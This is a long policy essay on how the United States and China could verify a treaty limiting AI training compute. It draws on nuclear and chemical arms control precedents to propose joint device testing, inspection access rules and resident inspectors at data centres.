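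By one optimistic count that the Institute for Progress (IFP) cites, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Two events in spring 2026 tried to enlarge the field. At Uppsala University in April, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with data on past treaties. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) takes up a question from that event about how to measure the intensity of verification. In May more than 100 researchers and engineers met in San Francisco for the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026). The organisers offered research grants afterwards and pointed participants to a hackathon and an incubator run by other groups. All eleven named speakers came from American, British or Canadian institutions. These speakers can improve the tools, but a Chinese official would have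 little reason to trust the result.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, identifies a good subject for a joint test. Participants thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and useful to companies. A developer wants to know if an insider has tampered with its model, and a customer wants to know that the model on offer is the one that passed an independent evaluation. Work on this check would therefore be worthwhile even if no treaty followed.

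IFP suggests that the talks with China cover which verification tools the two countries would use and whether they or a third party would operate them. But most of its programme is domestic. A consortium of government and industry would set up shared test hardware and later a fully verifiable data centre. It would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

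The contest is a good idea, though IFP acknowledges that no competition will match the attacks of a major state's intelligence service. IFP also concedes that US government involvement could reduce foreign confidence in the tools, and that other governments would ideally help develop them or at least be able to observe. But it still puts speed ahead of foreign support. That may not save time in the end. CORRTEX already existed in 1987, and the United States still needed a joint experiment to make it acceptable to the Soviet Union.

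Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and recommend starting technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They expect trouble in turning good engineering into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. Few people who design network taps have negotiated who may handle them, and Panda and McKeon think nuclear experience can help with this transition.

Cooperating with a rival could give away something dangerous. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider whether joint research would speed up AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or let a partner plant a back door in shared equipment. They compare four areas of safety research and conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for rivals to work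 on together. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

Their conclusion is convincing for taps, seals and power meters. It is less convincing for methods that can only be tested on the newest chips or the best models, because testing them would reveal something valuable to the rival. A joint programme can mostly avoid this by using older chips and a model whose weights are already public, much as Norway and Britain used cobalt as a stand-in.

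### A joint programme in six steps

The two sides would begin by agreeing on one narrow claim, such as "for one week, this rack ran only the model whose fingerprint we both recorded." They would also set the smallest violation that counts, perhaps any other job that takes more than 1% of the rack's time, or about 100 minutes in the week. This step has failed if they can't write down an observation that both agree would prove the claim false. It is also a bad sign if the claim keeps growing, because negotiators may be using the test to argue about the whole treaty.

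Next they would publish the design, including circuit diagrams, software and a list of everything the device records. Daley warns against also publishing instructions for cheating. Details of the most sensitive attacks could go to a panel that both sides trust, which would release its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty but not how the attacks work. The design is not ready if an independent team can't build a working device from the published documents, or if either side insists on keeping a component secret.

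Each country then builds a copy, and engineers check that both copies always give the same verdict on the same recorded data. An unexplained disagreement means the design is ambiguous or someone has altered a copy, and work should stop until the engineers know which. Cheap parts allow a stronger check than the choice between two sets in the 1990 protocol. If the inspecting side supplies ten optical splitters and the host examines nine at random, a single doctored splitter has a one in ten chance of being used. Computers are too expensive for this. IFP puts a top-end server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million.

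In the fourth step, each side attacks the design, first trying to make it leak information and then trying to fool it. Daley recommends that the sides agree in advance on what the attacker can do, disclose who is paying, and have others repeat the important results. Successful attacks are welcome at this stage. The step fails if repairs keep failing, or if one side will not let the other examine a device unsupervised. It can also fail without anyone noticing, because an intelligence service that finds a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret for later use, and prizes will not change that. Simple devices have fewer places where such a flaw could exist, which is a good argument for accepting a cruder measurement to get a device that both sides fully understand.

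Fifth, the two sides would run a mock inspection with real people in a working data centre. The host's team would run forbidden jobs in some weeks and behave honestly in others, without telling the inspectors which. This would take many trials. If the inspectors catch all 20 of 20 planted violations, the two sides can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above 86%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 95%, they would need 59 successes in a row. False alarms also matter, because a device that wrongly flags an honest rack in 1% of weekly checks would produce about 14 false alarms a week at the example site, which has 1,400 racks.

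The host should also plant a harmless secret, such as an invented training schedule, and ask the inspecting side's analysts to recover it from the data the inspection gave them. If they can, the check leaks secrets, even if it detects violations well. If the first mock inspection goes perfectly, it was probably too easy. Afterwards, the teams should swap roles and repeat the exercise in the other country, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1988.

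Lawyers and engineers would write the protocol together only after the mock inspection, working from its record. The protocol would cover who delivers the equipment, who chooses between copies, what inspectors may carry and what happens when they find something like the rock samples in the American crates. The two sides could test the text by giving it to teams who took no part in the exercise. If these teams have to stop and negotiate over who may open a cabinet, the protocol needs another draft. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from the nuclear record, favours starting with an incomplete system that states can extend quickly once the political will exists. A protocol for a single claim would be such a system.

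The time the six steps take depends mostly on how much the governments want them. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to go from a summit decision to the first explosion. Britain and Norway took more than two years to reach their main exercise, and international scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the full nuclear test ban. AI hardware changes too fast for the slower timetables, so Daley suggests short cycles that the parties can revise. The protocol should therefore set a date for retesting the device on the next generation of chips, and give each side the right to a practice inspection every year, as the 1990 protocol did with its smaller explosions.

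## Setting the inspectors' rights of access

*Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had a 500-page verification protocol. A protocol turns a general right to inspect into specific rules about which buildings inspectors may enter, how often and at what notice, what they may carry, photograph and read, who accompanies them, and whether the host country's courts can try them. Inspectors and site managers will have to argue on site about anything the negotiators leave out.

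The INF Treaty of 1987 and New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, are no longer in force, but they are useful models because under both, the two nuclear powers sent officials into each other's missile bases.

### Five kinds of inspection under the INF Treaty

The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it the first US-Soviet arms control treaty with intrusive checks. Each side listed its missiles, bases and support sites, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors could visit only listed sites. The team sizes below come from the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online.

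| Inspection | Purpose | How often | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declaration | At every listed site except missile factories, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | 10 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a base had shut | Within 60 days of the planned closure | 10 |
| Short-notice | Recount at a site of the inspecting side's choice, open or closed | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five | 10 |
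| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles | Throughout the process | 20 |
| Continuous | Watch the gates of one missile plant in each country | Permanently, for up to 13 years | 30 |

All five have a counterpart in a compute treaty. For example, a close-out inspection would confirm that a host had emptied a data centre, and an elimination inspection would confirm that it had scrapped its old chips.

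A short-notice inspection began at an agreed airport, such as Moscow or Irkutsk. There the team leader named the site to be inspected, and the host had nine hours to take the team to it. On arrival the escorts handed over a plan showing every missile and launcher, and the briefings could take no more than an hour in total. The inspectors had 24 hours to inspect the site, or 32 if the escorts agreed. They worked in groups of at least two, could guard the exits, and could stop any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Afterwards the two sides had four hours to complete a factual report. Both signed it, and the host could add comments.

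Nine hours gives a host little time to hide a missile base. But a host could stop a forbidden training run in seconds, and in nine hours it might even wheel out 14 racks weighing more than a tonne each. Short notice therefore can't replace devices that record all the time. If taps and gate cameras are already running, the treaty can give the host more notice without weakening verification much.

The annual quota also needs rethinking, because the number of data centres is growing, whereas the INF quota could shrink as the parties closed bases. Twenty visits a year would reach each of 100 listed sites about once in five years, and each of 200 sites only once in ten. A quota set as a share of the listed sites would grow with their number. The INF quota also ran by calendar year, so an inspecting side that had used all its visits by the end of October left the host free from quota inspections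 for two months. Letting unused visits carry over would encourage the inspecting side to keep some in reserve.

Some of the missiles were based in allied countries, which also had to consent to inspections. Neither side could use more than half of its yearly short-notice visits in any one of those countries. A compute treaty would need similar consent from other countries where American or Chinese companies run large numbers of chips.

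### Equipment, photographs and immunity

INF inspectors could bring measuring tapes, scales, radiation detectors, cameras and any other equipment the two sides agreed on. The escorts examined everything at the airport and could lock up anything unrelated to the inspection. Equipment that stayed in the country was kept in a store that neither side could open alone. Inspectors could not take photographs themselves. An escort took them on request with the inspecting side's instant camera, and each side kept a print.

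If an object puzzled the inspectors, they asked the escorts to explain it. If the explanation didn't satisfy them, the host photographed the object and both sides put the question in the report. This kept a disagreement about one shed from stopping the whole inspection.

The host's courts could not try inspectors unless the inspecting side waived their immunity, and inspectors' papers had the same protection as a diplomat's. The host's main remedy against spying was to keep people out. Each side submitted lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors, and the other side had 20 days to respond to the names. The host could later have any inspector who broke the rules removed from the country.

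These rules assume that an inspector's papers and equipment are separate. The host could examine the inspector's scales but not the inspector's notes, and a laptop containing notes falls under both rules. The easiest solution for a data centre is to ban personal electronics and provide paper and agreed instruments that have no radio.

The INF Treaty's rule about size is harder to adapt. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, its launcher or its support equipment. They could only view and measure smaller things from outside, so they couldn't open most desks and filing cabinets. A board of AI chips fits in a suitcase, so a size limit based on it would exempt almost nothing from searches.

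Rooms could be exempted from routine inspection based on their electrical capacity instead of their size. If a 72-chip rack draws 130 kilowatts, each chip uses about 1.8 kilowatts, so a room whose wiring carries no more than 10 kilowatts can run five chips at most. Inspectors could check the wiring once and then leave such rooms alone. The exemption could not cover storerooms, because chips that are switched off need no power.

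### What happened to the two treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The ban had no end date, but the right to short-notice inspections expired after 13 years, in 2001. The State Department accused Russia of violations every year from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew in 2019, after the ban had gone 18 years without inspections. Inspectors might not have settled the dispute, since they could enter only listed sites, but a compute treaty should still give inspectors access for as long as its limits apply.

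New START allowed 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), ten of them, called Type One, took place at short notice at bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The other eight, called Type Two, dealt with weapons and launchers that were not deployed. The rules were as detailed as the INF Treaty's. For example, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* (NTI's copy) gave each side ten days to object to the types of aircraft that would bring the other's inspectors.

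Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Negotiators of a compute treaty should therefore decide in advance what continues when inspectors can't travel. Taps, seals and cameras could keep recording, and missed visits could carry over.

### Three inspections or seven

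In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

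Suppose that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors visited the sites of three tremors picked at random, they would have a 28% chance of including at least one test. Seven visits would raise the chance to 55%. A seismologist could work out both figures but could not tell a president whether 55% was enough, so Daley is right in that respect.

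But uncertainty explains the American number better than the Soviet one. The Soviet government knew whether it was testing, and it wanted to limit foreigners' access to its territory. The two governments were weighing different risks, which may be partly why they found it hard to agree on a number in between.

Technology also affects how likely a given number of inspections is to find a violation. If better seismometers had reduced the unexplained tremors from 50 to 15, with the same five tests among them, three visits would have had a 74% chance of finding at least one test, a better chance than seven visits with the older instruments. The number of visits needed therefore depended partly on the technology, though how much risk to accept was a political choice.

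New START gives some support to this second point. The older START treaty allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, of four types, and New START reduced the number to 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives practical reasons for the reduction: a Type One inspection covered as much as two earlier ones, and Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect.

Daley notes that in 1963 the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a complete ban. For a compute treaty, it makes sense to agree first on the smallest violation that matters and the acceptable chance of missing it, and then to work out the number of visits from those two figures. That number can fall as the instruments improve. Governments that start with the number will probably still be defending it at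 home long after the reasons for it have changed.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to open commercial plants to inspectors without exposing their trade secrets. It does this through managed access, which lets inspectors check what they need while the host shields anything unrelated to the treaty. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the fullest rules. They apply to challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another, but the methods would suit routine visits too.

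The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can. It may protect national security, but may not use this right to hide a violation. Inspectors begin with the least intrusive method they consider adequate and collect only facts relevant to the suspicion.

Shrouding is the simplest form of protection. The host covers a sensitive machine, or removes the papers from an office before the inspectors come in. It may also limit a chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.

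Random selective access limits how much inspectors see without letting the host decide what they see. The host might allow inspectors into 20 of 200 storerooms, and the inspectors choose which 20. A host that has hidden something in one room then runs a 10% risk of discovery at each visit. This method fails if the host learns the choice in advance, so inspectors should choose the rooms at the site.

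If the host refuses full access, it owes the inspectors other evidence, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. This duty is weak because the annex asks only for "every reasonable effort", and nobody at the site can rule on what is reasonable. The INF Treaty was stricter about closed bases, where the host had to satisfy the inspectors that any covered object as large as a banned missile was something else. A compute treaty should put the burden of proof on the host in the same way, with a deadline.

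Routine chemical inspections avoid many of these arguments. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention tells companies to expect a briefing of up to three hours, which includes access restrictions and confidentiality rules. Inspectors may then move freely, ask questions and examine relevant records, within the terms of any agreement covering that plant. A similar agreement for each data centre would let the two sides settle most disputes once, using the floor plan.

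Daley's model for an AI agreement relies on declared training runs, computer records and chip inventories, with managed access when the evidence suggests a violation. This exposes few secrets in normal times, but inspectors might see a building for the first time during a crisis, with no earlier visit to compare it with. A baseline inspection and occasional routine visits would avoid that.

### What a data centre may cover

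Negotiators can't simply copy the chemical weapons inspection rules, which let the host shroud "computer or electronic systems" and log them off. Those systems are incidental in a chemical plant, but inspectors would visit a data centre specifically to examine them.

A better rule would keep visible anything needed to count the chips and trace their connections. This includes serial numbers, both ends of every cable, the taps and their seals, power lines, and every door large enough for a rack. The host could cover screens, whiteboards and customers' names, and keep inspectors away from the contents of storage drives, but the inspectors would still need to see where the drives are and what they connect to.

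*Verification for International AI Governance* takes an optimistic view of inspection, which it treats as a trade-off between transparency and security. The trade-off gets worse if the information is very sensitive or if inspectors see much more than they need. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. The trade-off eases if the other side's spies already know what a visit would reveal. A data centre is an easy case by these standards because someone walking through it sees cabinets and cables but no code, prompts or model weights.

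This is persuasive for military secrets but less so for commercial ones, which the report does not fully explore. A specialist could learn a lot from how a leading company connects and cools 1,400 racks, and inspectors have to trace the connections as part of their job. The argument also applies only to what inspectors can perceive with their own senses. An inspector with a power meter could start to learn when the company trains its models, so the host has more to gain from negotiating over what equipment inspectors may bring than over the curtains.

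Inspectors who read serial numbers could also help their government enforce export controls. INF inspectors had to keep what they learned confidential unless their own government permitted disclosure, and the host could not veto that permission. Under the same rule, American inspectors could read the serial number of a smuggled Nvidia chip in China, and their government could use it to trace the seller. China would probably insist that neither side use inspection data this way. Washington could agree, but China would have trouble checking that it complied. One partial remedy is to scramble each serial number so that inspectors can match it against the declaration but not against a manufacturer's sales records.

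Military systems need their own building, as the Oxford report advises. The location of the armed forces' chips may itself be secret, because an enemy could attack them. If one hall of a data centre serves the military, the host will either refuse entry or cover so much that the visit proves little.

A host could also exploit the exception by calling a forbidden training cluster military. For sites that already mix military and civilian uses, the treaty could set a date by which the military equipment has to leave, and let inspectors meter the power going into the hall that houses it until then. This wouldn't cover military chips elsewhere, but the report suggests that special hardware might one day monitor them without revealing their exact locations.

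### Changing the rules as hardware changes

Changing the INF Treaty's limits required a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify, but a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, could improve the inspection procedures by agreement without amending the treaty. The U.S. State Department's account shows that the parties were still settling details after signing, and that they agreed to apply what they had worked out without waiting to put it into a signed document.

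A compute treaty would need such a body even more, because new models of AI hardware come out every year or two, unlike the missiles of 1987. The commission could approve new instruments and decide which parts of a new rack the host may cover. It should not be able to raise the limit on chips, because legislatures would expect to approve any increase themselves.

The commission would act only by agreement, so either side could block a change. A host might install a new type of rack and then delay any decision on how to inspect it. To discourage this, the treaty could require the host to show the commission a sample rack six months before installing the type, and could keep the old access rules in force until both sides agree on new ones. The inspecting side might also stall if the old rules revealed more than the new ones would. A host that finds the old rules too revealing could wait to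 install the racks, but it would go without their computing power in the meantime.

### A sample access schedule

The schedule below is an example for the imaginary data centre with 1,400 racks. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation, and several follow the INF Treaty.

| Subject | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Area | Everything inside the fence on the agreed plan, including the loading dock, spare-parts store and substation. Offices are exempt if their wiring carries no more than 10 kilowatts. No military equipment on the site. |
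| Baseline inspection | Ten pairs of inspectors check every rack over four weeks. |
| Short-notice visits | Each year, visits equal to 20% of the country's listed sites. Any site may come up more than once, and unused visits carry over. |
| Notice | 24 hours before the team lands. The team names the site at the airport and reaches it within nine hours. It names the racks only on arrival. |
| Team | Ten inspectors working in pairs, at least two of whom speak the host's language. The host provides at least ten escorts, including technicians who can open racks. |
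| Duration | 24 hours, or 32 if the host agrees. Four pairs open 40 racks of their choice while the fifth watches the exits. |
| Must stay visible | Chips and serial numbers in the chosen racks; both ends of their cables; taps, seals, power lines and large doors throughout the site. |
| Host may cover | Screens, whiteboards, customers' names and labels on storage drives. |
| Alternative evidence | Before the visit ends, the host must show by other means that a covered area holds no undeclared chips. If it can't, both sides record the area as unresolved. |
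| Equipment | Tape measure, torch, fibre microscope, seal reader and agreed power meter, none with a radio. The host examines them first. No phones or laptops. |
| Photographs | An escort takes them on request with the inspecting side's camera. Each side keeps a signed copy. |
| Records | Deliveries, repairs, disposals and electricity use. No code, prompts, weights or customer data. |
| Immunity | The host's courts may not try inspectors for official acts, even after they leave. The host may expel anyone who breaks the rules. |
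| Use of findings | Only to judge compliance with the treaty, and never to enforce export controls. |
| Report | Both sides sign it within four hours. The host may add comments. |
| Changes | A joint commission meets twice a year and sees a sample of any new rack six months before the host installs it. |

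## Stationing inspectors at data centres

The example data centre changes too quickly to be monitored by visits alone. A visiting team can open 40 of its 1,400 racks in 24 hours. In that time the data centre would replace about 14 failed chips, and its chips together could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in one draft treaty, in under three hours. Resident inspectors, who stay for months or years, can attend every repair and delivery. They can check that nobody adds chips, moves cables or interferes with the instruments that measure the computing, though they can't see what the chips are computing any better than visitors can.

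Scher and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how feasible this work is and how long it would take to set up in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). A feasibility rating of "high" means that they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

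| Task at the data centre | Feasibility | Time to design and set up |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and count the chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Check the chips for tampering | High | Under 1 year |
| Aim cameras at the chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Confirm that chips are unplugged | High | Under 1 year |
| Watch the fence and gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Give each chip an identity that is hard to forge | High | 1–3 years |
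| Fit seals or packaging that show tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Compare power use with the declared chips | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Audit the site's security | Medium | 1–4 years |

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them. They assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. That is plausible for counting chips and putting up cameras, but several other items in the table would take a year or more.

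### From the floor plan to the baseline inspection

Before counting anything, the inspectors need to know that they have seen every room. They measure the rooms, add the thickness of the walls and compare the total with the building's external measurements. A hidden room could be small, since fourteen racks with space to walk around them need only about 40 square metres, roughly 1% of the example site's computer halls. Buildings often differ from their drawings for innocent reasons, so the host should correct the plan first, and both sides should sign the corrected version.

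Inspectors can also look for a hidden room by tracing power lines and cooling pipes, since the chips inside would need both. They can follow them from the substation and the pumps to each rack, looking for branches that are not on the plan. They can also compare the site's power use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart rate this only "medium", because a mixture of old and new chips, or of AI chips and ordinary computers, makes the expected figure uncertain. If the estimate for the whole site could be off by 3%, 14 undeclared racks would fall within the margin of error. A separate meter on each row of 20 racks would show one extra rack as a 5% rise.

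The baseline inspection takes ten pairs of inspectors about four weeks. During that time, a host that had secretly removed some chips could hide the loss by moving others from a hall the inspectors had finished to one they had not yet reached, where the inspectors would count them again. To prevent this, the inspectors should work hall by hall, seal each rack as soon as they have counted it, and watch any equipment that moves between halls.

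A determined cheat can forge an ordinary serial number. A secret key inside the chip would be harder to forge, as would tiny manufacturing differences that make every chip respond in its own way. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but nobody knows how well it would resist an attack by a state. In the meantime, inspectors could photograph fine marks on a sample of chips and compare the pictures later, as the British and Norwegian teams did with the glitter on their seals.

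The inspectors also record where every cable goes. This allows one of the methods that Scher and Thiergart consider most promising if a treaty comes soon, in which the host divides its chips into small "pods" of perhaps 128. Cables inside a pod are fast, but the only connection out of it is slow. A link of 100 megabits a second can carry about two million words of text a second, which is plenty for answering prompts. But training a model with a trillion weights across several pods would require many thousands of exchanges, and sending one full set of adjustments over that link would take around 44 hours. Inspectors and cameras can confirm the cabling without seeing any code.

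The slow link would hamper permitted work with images and video. Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges, which weakens the method. And the method can't enforce a very low limit, because one 72-chip rack could reach 10^24 operations by itself in about 160 days.

### Seals and cameras

Once the inspectors have checked a rack, they put seals on its doors, on the boxes that hold the network taps and on any unused network sockets. A seal only shows that someone has opened something, so it deters tampering only if breaking it has consequences. With two seals on each rack, the example site would have 2,800 on the racks alone. At one minute per seal, a pair of inspectors could look at all of them in six working days.

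Most data centres already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own. The cameras should point at the racks, to record anyone swapping chips or changing a cable, and away from screens and desks. If a camera fails, the inspectors should recheck every seal in its view before trusting that part of the hall again. The two sides also need to agree in advance on where the recordings will be kept and who may watch them. A disagreement about recordings helped delay the most important instrument in the best precedent for resident inspectors.

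### The watched gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near an American rocket plant at Magna, Utah. Neither country had accepted round-the-clock foreign inspectors at an arms factory before. The On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that ran the inspections, describes both posts in *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of its official history.

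The opening of the chapter, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, explains the choice of Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The main difference was inside, where the second stage was 2.87 metres long in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in an SS-25.

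The United States had no comparable plant, since it had stopped making the motors for its own banned missile, the Pershing II, in June 1987. To reciprocate, it opened the factory at Magna, which had made those motors and still made others for rockets. At each post, up to 30 inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, the Americans could also have eight missile canisters a year opened in front of them.

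The Americans began work on 2 July 1988. The Soviet team waited until 5 July because its leader did not want to start on the American national holiday. At Votkinsk, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, each shift consisted of a duty officer and three inspectors. They worked in pairs, walked the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked every vehicle and railway wagon that left. Soviet escorts watched every measurement, and the results went onto agreed forms. At the end of each month the team compiled a report in two originals, one for each side.

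At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, but the Soviet inspectors could ignore most of them. The Americans had to declare any departing vehicle big enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II missile and send it out by one specially built road. There the inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod, looking for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres.

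A private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans, including engineers, linguists and cooks. Its nurse at Votkinsk, Phyllis Sanders, also took 12-hour shifts watching the gate. Sanders recalled that the team lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave, and was often refused. The Soviet team in Magna, Utah, lived in a new housing complex with a swimming pool and spoke at local clubs, always with escorts. Each side watched how the other treated its people, and Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up conditions at Magna.

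By June 1989 the Americans had traffic gates, cameras and infrared sensors that measured the outline of passing vehicles. They still lacked their most important instrument, CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway wagon, which could measure a missile's second stage inside a closed canister. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that it was the only part of the verification system behind schedule. Opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace.

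*U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* records that Soviet officials saw a full-scale model of the scanning equipment in New Mexico in April 1988. The two governments signed detailed rules for using the equipment in December 1989, and the Americans finished installing it in January 1990. But in late February the Soviet side raised new concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the procedures for joint operation and the safety of the X-rays.

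On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave the wagon in a shelter inside the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments considered the problem. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the wagon away and would send out more without a scan. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared this a denial of treaty rights. He ordered photographs and asked the plant to open the canister, which it did. Two more wagons left that day after being inspected only by hand.

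The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the machine that met the Soviet concerns without making it less useful. The machine was operating by the end of March, nearly 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than two years for a watched gate therefore looks only just realistic for two governments that had already ratified the right to build one.

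From then on, the United States had good evidence that no SS-20 was leaving Votkinsk disguised as an SS-25. Earlier it had relied on outside measurements and on opening eight canisters a year. If the plant had shipped 60 missiles in a year and one had been an SS-20, opening eight at random would have had only a 13% chance of finding it. Even with the scanner, the inspectors could not tell what workers were doing inside the plant, whether another factory was making missiles, or whether older ones remained hidden elsewhere.

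The post at Magna had less to verify, because the Pershing II line had already closed. The Soviet team also had the right to an X-ray machine but decided not to install one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. Magna's main value was in making Votkinsk politically acceptable. The agency wrote the history itself, so its favourable verdict on the remaining work deserves some caution. Still, the posts lasted, and the later START treaty extended the American mission beyond the 13 years that the INF Treaty allowed, according to The Moscow Times.

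The dispute suggests that a compute treaty should specify what happens when the two sides disagree about an instrument, including where the disputed equipment is kept, for how long, who watches it, and which cruder check the inspectors may use instead. Peterson could demand that a canister be opened because the protocol already provided for it.

### What a gate would miss at a data centre

The inspectors at Votkinsk watched traffic in one direction for an object longer than a bus. Inspectors at a data centre would have to watch both directions, since a host might bring in undeclared chips or take declared ones to a hidden site. The chips are also small. If a board of four fits in a suitcase, 18 suitcases could hold all the chips in a rack. Inspectors would have to check every parcel and bag, including those of several hundred employees, and could not wave most vehicles through as the Soviet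 team did at Magna.

The more basic difference is that missiles have to leave their plant through a gate, whereas a trained model's weights can leave a data centre by cable. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes. They fit on a storage drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a fast fibre connection can transmit them in under three minutes. Inspectors at the gate would therefore have no object to count after a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart see gate checks only as a way to control equipment, and suggest that the two sides might also want to monitor network traffic jointly.

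The Votkinsk model suits chip factories better than data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, and every chip has to physically leave one of them. Inspectors at the factory gates could start the record that inspectors at data centres later check. Scher and Thiergart rate inspection and continuous monitoring of the factories as highly feasible within a year.

### Repairs and shift changes

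Repairs are the hardest part of the routine, because they give the host a legitimate reason to break a seal. Under a workable procedure, the host logs the fault and tells the inspectors which rack it needs to open. Two inspectors check the seal and cut it, then watch the technician work. They record the serial numbers of the old and new parts, confirm that the cabling has not changed, and put on a new seal. The host could group routine repairs into daily rounds and call the inspectors immediately only for urgent ones.

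The old parts need as much attention as the new ones. Fourteen failed chips a day add up to about 5,100 a year, enough to fill 71 racks. If a tenth of the reported failures were false, the host could remove seven racks' worth of working chips a year as scrap. Inspectors should therefore keep failed chips in a locked store that neither side can open alone, until they have watched the chips being destroyed or shipped to a declared repair centre.

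Both teams could easily miss work that begins in one shift and ends in the next, so the shifts should overlap by about half an hour. During that time, the two teams would go through the list of open racks, broken seals, failed cameras and parts awaiting a decision, and both team leaders would sign it. If a rack is open at the handover, someone from the outgoing shift would stay until the incoming inspectors have seen it. Written records matter more when people leave often, as at Votkinsk, where from late 1989 most American team leaders stayed for only a month or two at a time.

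### Continuous inspection or no power

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would make resident inspectors a condition of using large numbers of chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

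Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. If a developer had permission for a medium-sized training run, inspectors would also check that the run used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant features inside the chips to eventually take over some of this work. They don't want to rely on remote checks yet, partly because an owner could decline to install the necessary software.

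*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues for such a ban, and its website has notes on a similar draft treaty. According to those notes, until remote monitoring is secure, the chips must either be inspected continuously on site or stay off. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, because a country that admits inspectors can keep using its chips.

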